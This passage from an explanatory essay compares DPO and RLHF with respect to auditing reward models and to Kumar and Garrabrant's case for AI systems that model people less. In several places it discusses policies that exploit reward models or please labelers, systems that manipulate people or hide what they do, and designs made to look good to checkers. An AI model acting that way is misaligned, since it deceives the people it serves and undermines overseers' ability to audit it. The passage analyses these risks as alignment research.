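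It tested 26 reward models on chat questions, and most of them lost significant confidence after at least one kind of change. Translation and synonyms caused the most trouble, as the paraphrase tests of implicit rewards would suggest. Two of the models use DPO's implicit reward, and their results differed so much that having an implicit reward evidently doesn't determine how robust a scorer is. Tülu 2 13B had no significant loss from any of the ten changes. SOLAR 10.7B had significant losses from all five changes to the responses, and its losses from added formatting (0.91 standard deviations) and added length (0.77) were the largest in the comparison.

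Passing such tests doesn't show that a reward model describes the policy that trained on it. Reinforcement learning may stop long before the policy reaches the optimum, or the policy may be unable to express part of the reward. The policy may also find responses that no auditor tried and that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Qi and colleagues argue that DPO has an advantage here, because an explicit reward model can become unreliable as the policy's responses change, while the implicit reward stays in line with the policy throughout training. The implicit reward does so by definition, since it is calculated from the policy. It accurately records how the policy has changed, but that change may not match what people want.

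An inspector can use the same calculation on a policy trained with RLHF. If reinforcement learning had reached the exact optimum, the policy's log-ratio times beta would equal the explicit reward up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, with beta at 1, reinforcement learning stops early at probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The log-ratios are then −0.51, 0.15 and 0.56, so the gaps are 0.67 between A and B and 0.41 between B and C, while both gaps are 1 in the reward model. The policy has learned the right order, but with smaller gaps. With RLHF, an inspector can therefore compare what the reward model learned from the labels with what the policy learned from the reward model, which isn't possible with DPO.

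*Reward Auditor* offers some evidence that flaws in a reward model carry over to the policies trained with it. The researchers chose five reward models that had held up well against the audit's changes and five that hadn't. With each, they trained one policy normally and another with altered prompts and responses, then had GPT-5 compare the two on 100 prompts. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more its second policy tended to lose to the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

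That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the reward models came from the two extremes. If every model in the weak group did worse than every model in the strong group, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The experiment supports using the audit to separate good reward models from bad ones, but it provides much less evidence that the audit can rank two similar ones.

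### The case for modeling people less

Losing the reward network seems to make inspection harder, but it might also have a safety benefit. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that AI systems would be safer if they contained less information about people. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems far more capable than those that existed when they wrote, and they stress that their arguments aren't meant to be decisive.

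They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people evaluate things in practice, such as whether they approve of a result after a quick look. They use "human model" to mean a model of these practical evaluations, or of human thinking and behavior more generally. Preference labels record approval, so a reward network trained on them is a human model in this sense.

Their first concern is that human models make audits less independent. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a city, and people check the design before building it. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have made the design to look good, so the check provides less evidence that the design is good. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

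Removing the reward network does little to stop the policy from learning to please labelers, because DPO trains it on the same approval. If labelers prefer confident answers, the policy learns to sound confident, and an auditor who shares their taste will be too easily satisfied. In RLHF, the policy can also find ways to raise the reward model's score that no labeler ever saw. The original form of DPO avoids this by learning from a fixed set of pairs, but iterative DPO does not, because it trains on the policy's own new responses.

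The second group of concerns is about bugs. A system that contains detailed information about human preferences could do more harm if a bug affects how it uses that information. Kumar and Garrabrant's simplest example is an objective with the wrong sign. A system that mistakenly works against a puzzle-solving goal is probably less dangerous than one that mistakenly works against what people want.

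This can happen in DPO if someone swaps the columns for chosen and rejected responses. In the ideal case, the policy then optimizes the reversed reward. For A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it would give probabilities of 78%, 17% and 4%, so the probability of C, the best response, would fall from 20% to 4%. Developers using RLHF can catch this kind of mistake by testing the reward model before they train a policy on it, but in DPO they can find it only by testing a policy that has already started to learn the wrong preferences.

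A reversed policy doesn't even require new training. Rafailov and colleagues discuss methods that transfer what one model learned in fine-tuning to another while it generates text:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ adds the preferences from DPO to another model. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 and using the reference model as the base gives exactly the probabilities above. Anyone with the policy and its reference model can therefore use these preferences, even though no reward network exists.

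Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system with a good model of human psychology could use it to manipulate people or hide what it is doing. And if a system accurately represents people's values and tries to satisfy them, outsiders could gain leverage over it by threatening what those people care about. DPO offers little protection from either risk, because the policy starts as a language model that has already learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and the labels add information about what people approve of.

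Their last two concerns are that a detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and that a system trained to predict people might develop parts that pursue their own goals. They think the second risk increases only slightly. An explicit reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model, so DPO uses one fewer network of this kind, but the policy remains and is often the larger of the two.

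Following Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would require a much bigger change than replacing RLHF with DPO. They suggest training systems in computer-generated environments instead of on human text, and replacing human feedback with an independent algorithm. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly implements the second suggestion, but today's language models still begin with human text. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. They also say it isn't obvious how to get useful work out of a system that doesn't model people, because much of what people want from it is hard to specify in any other way.

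Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued the other side in a conversation with Garrabrant, published as a transcript in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He said that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. A system that does physics needs little information about people even if people grade its work, while one that writes advertisements needs a lot however it was trained. On this view, the choice between RLHF and DPO hardly affects how much a chatbot models people, because its task is to talk to them.

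Shah also pointed out that avoiding human models would mean giving up much of the benefit of human oversight. When people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, their feedback contains a lot of information about the people themselves, and the system will learn some of it. He thought this kind of oversight could make systems considerably safer and wanted much more work on it.

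Garrabrant's position had shifted somewhat by then. He had mainly worried that a system that models people might suddenly start to manipulate them, but now his main worry was that someone looking inside it couldn't tell modeling from manipulation. He thought researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people. He was far more pessimistic about distinguishing a system that reasons about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. DPO makes neither task easier. Its implicit reward shows which responses became more likely, but manipulative and helpful responses can both become more likely because labelers preferred similar ones.
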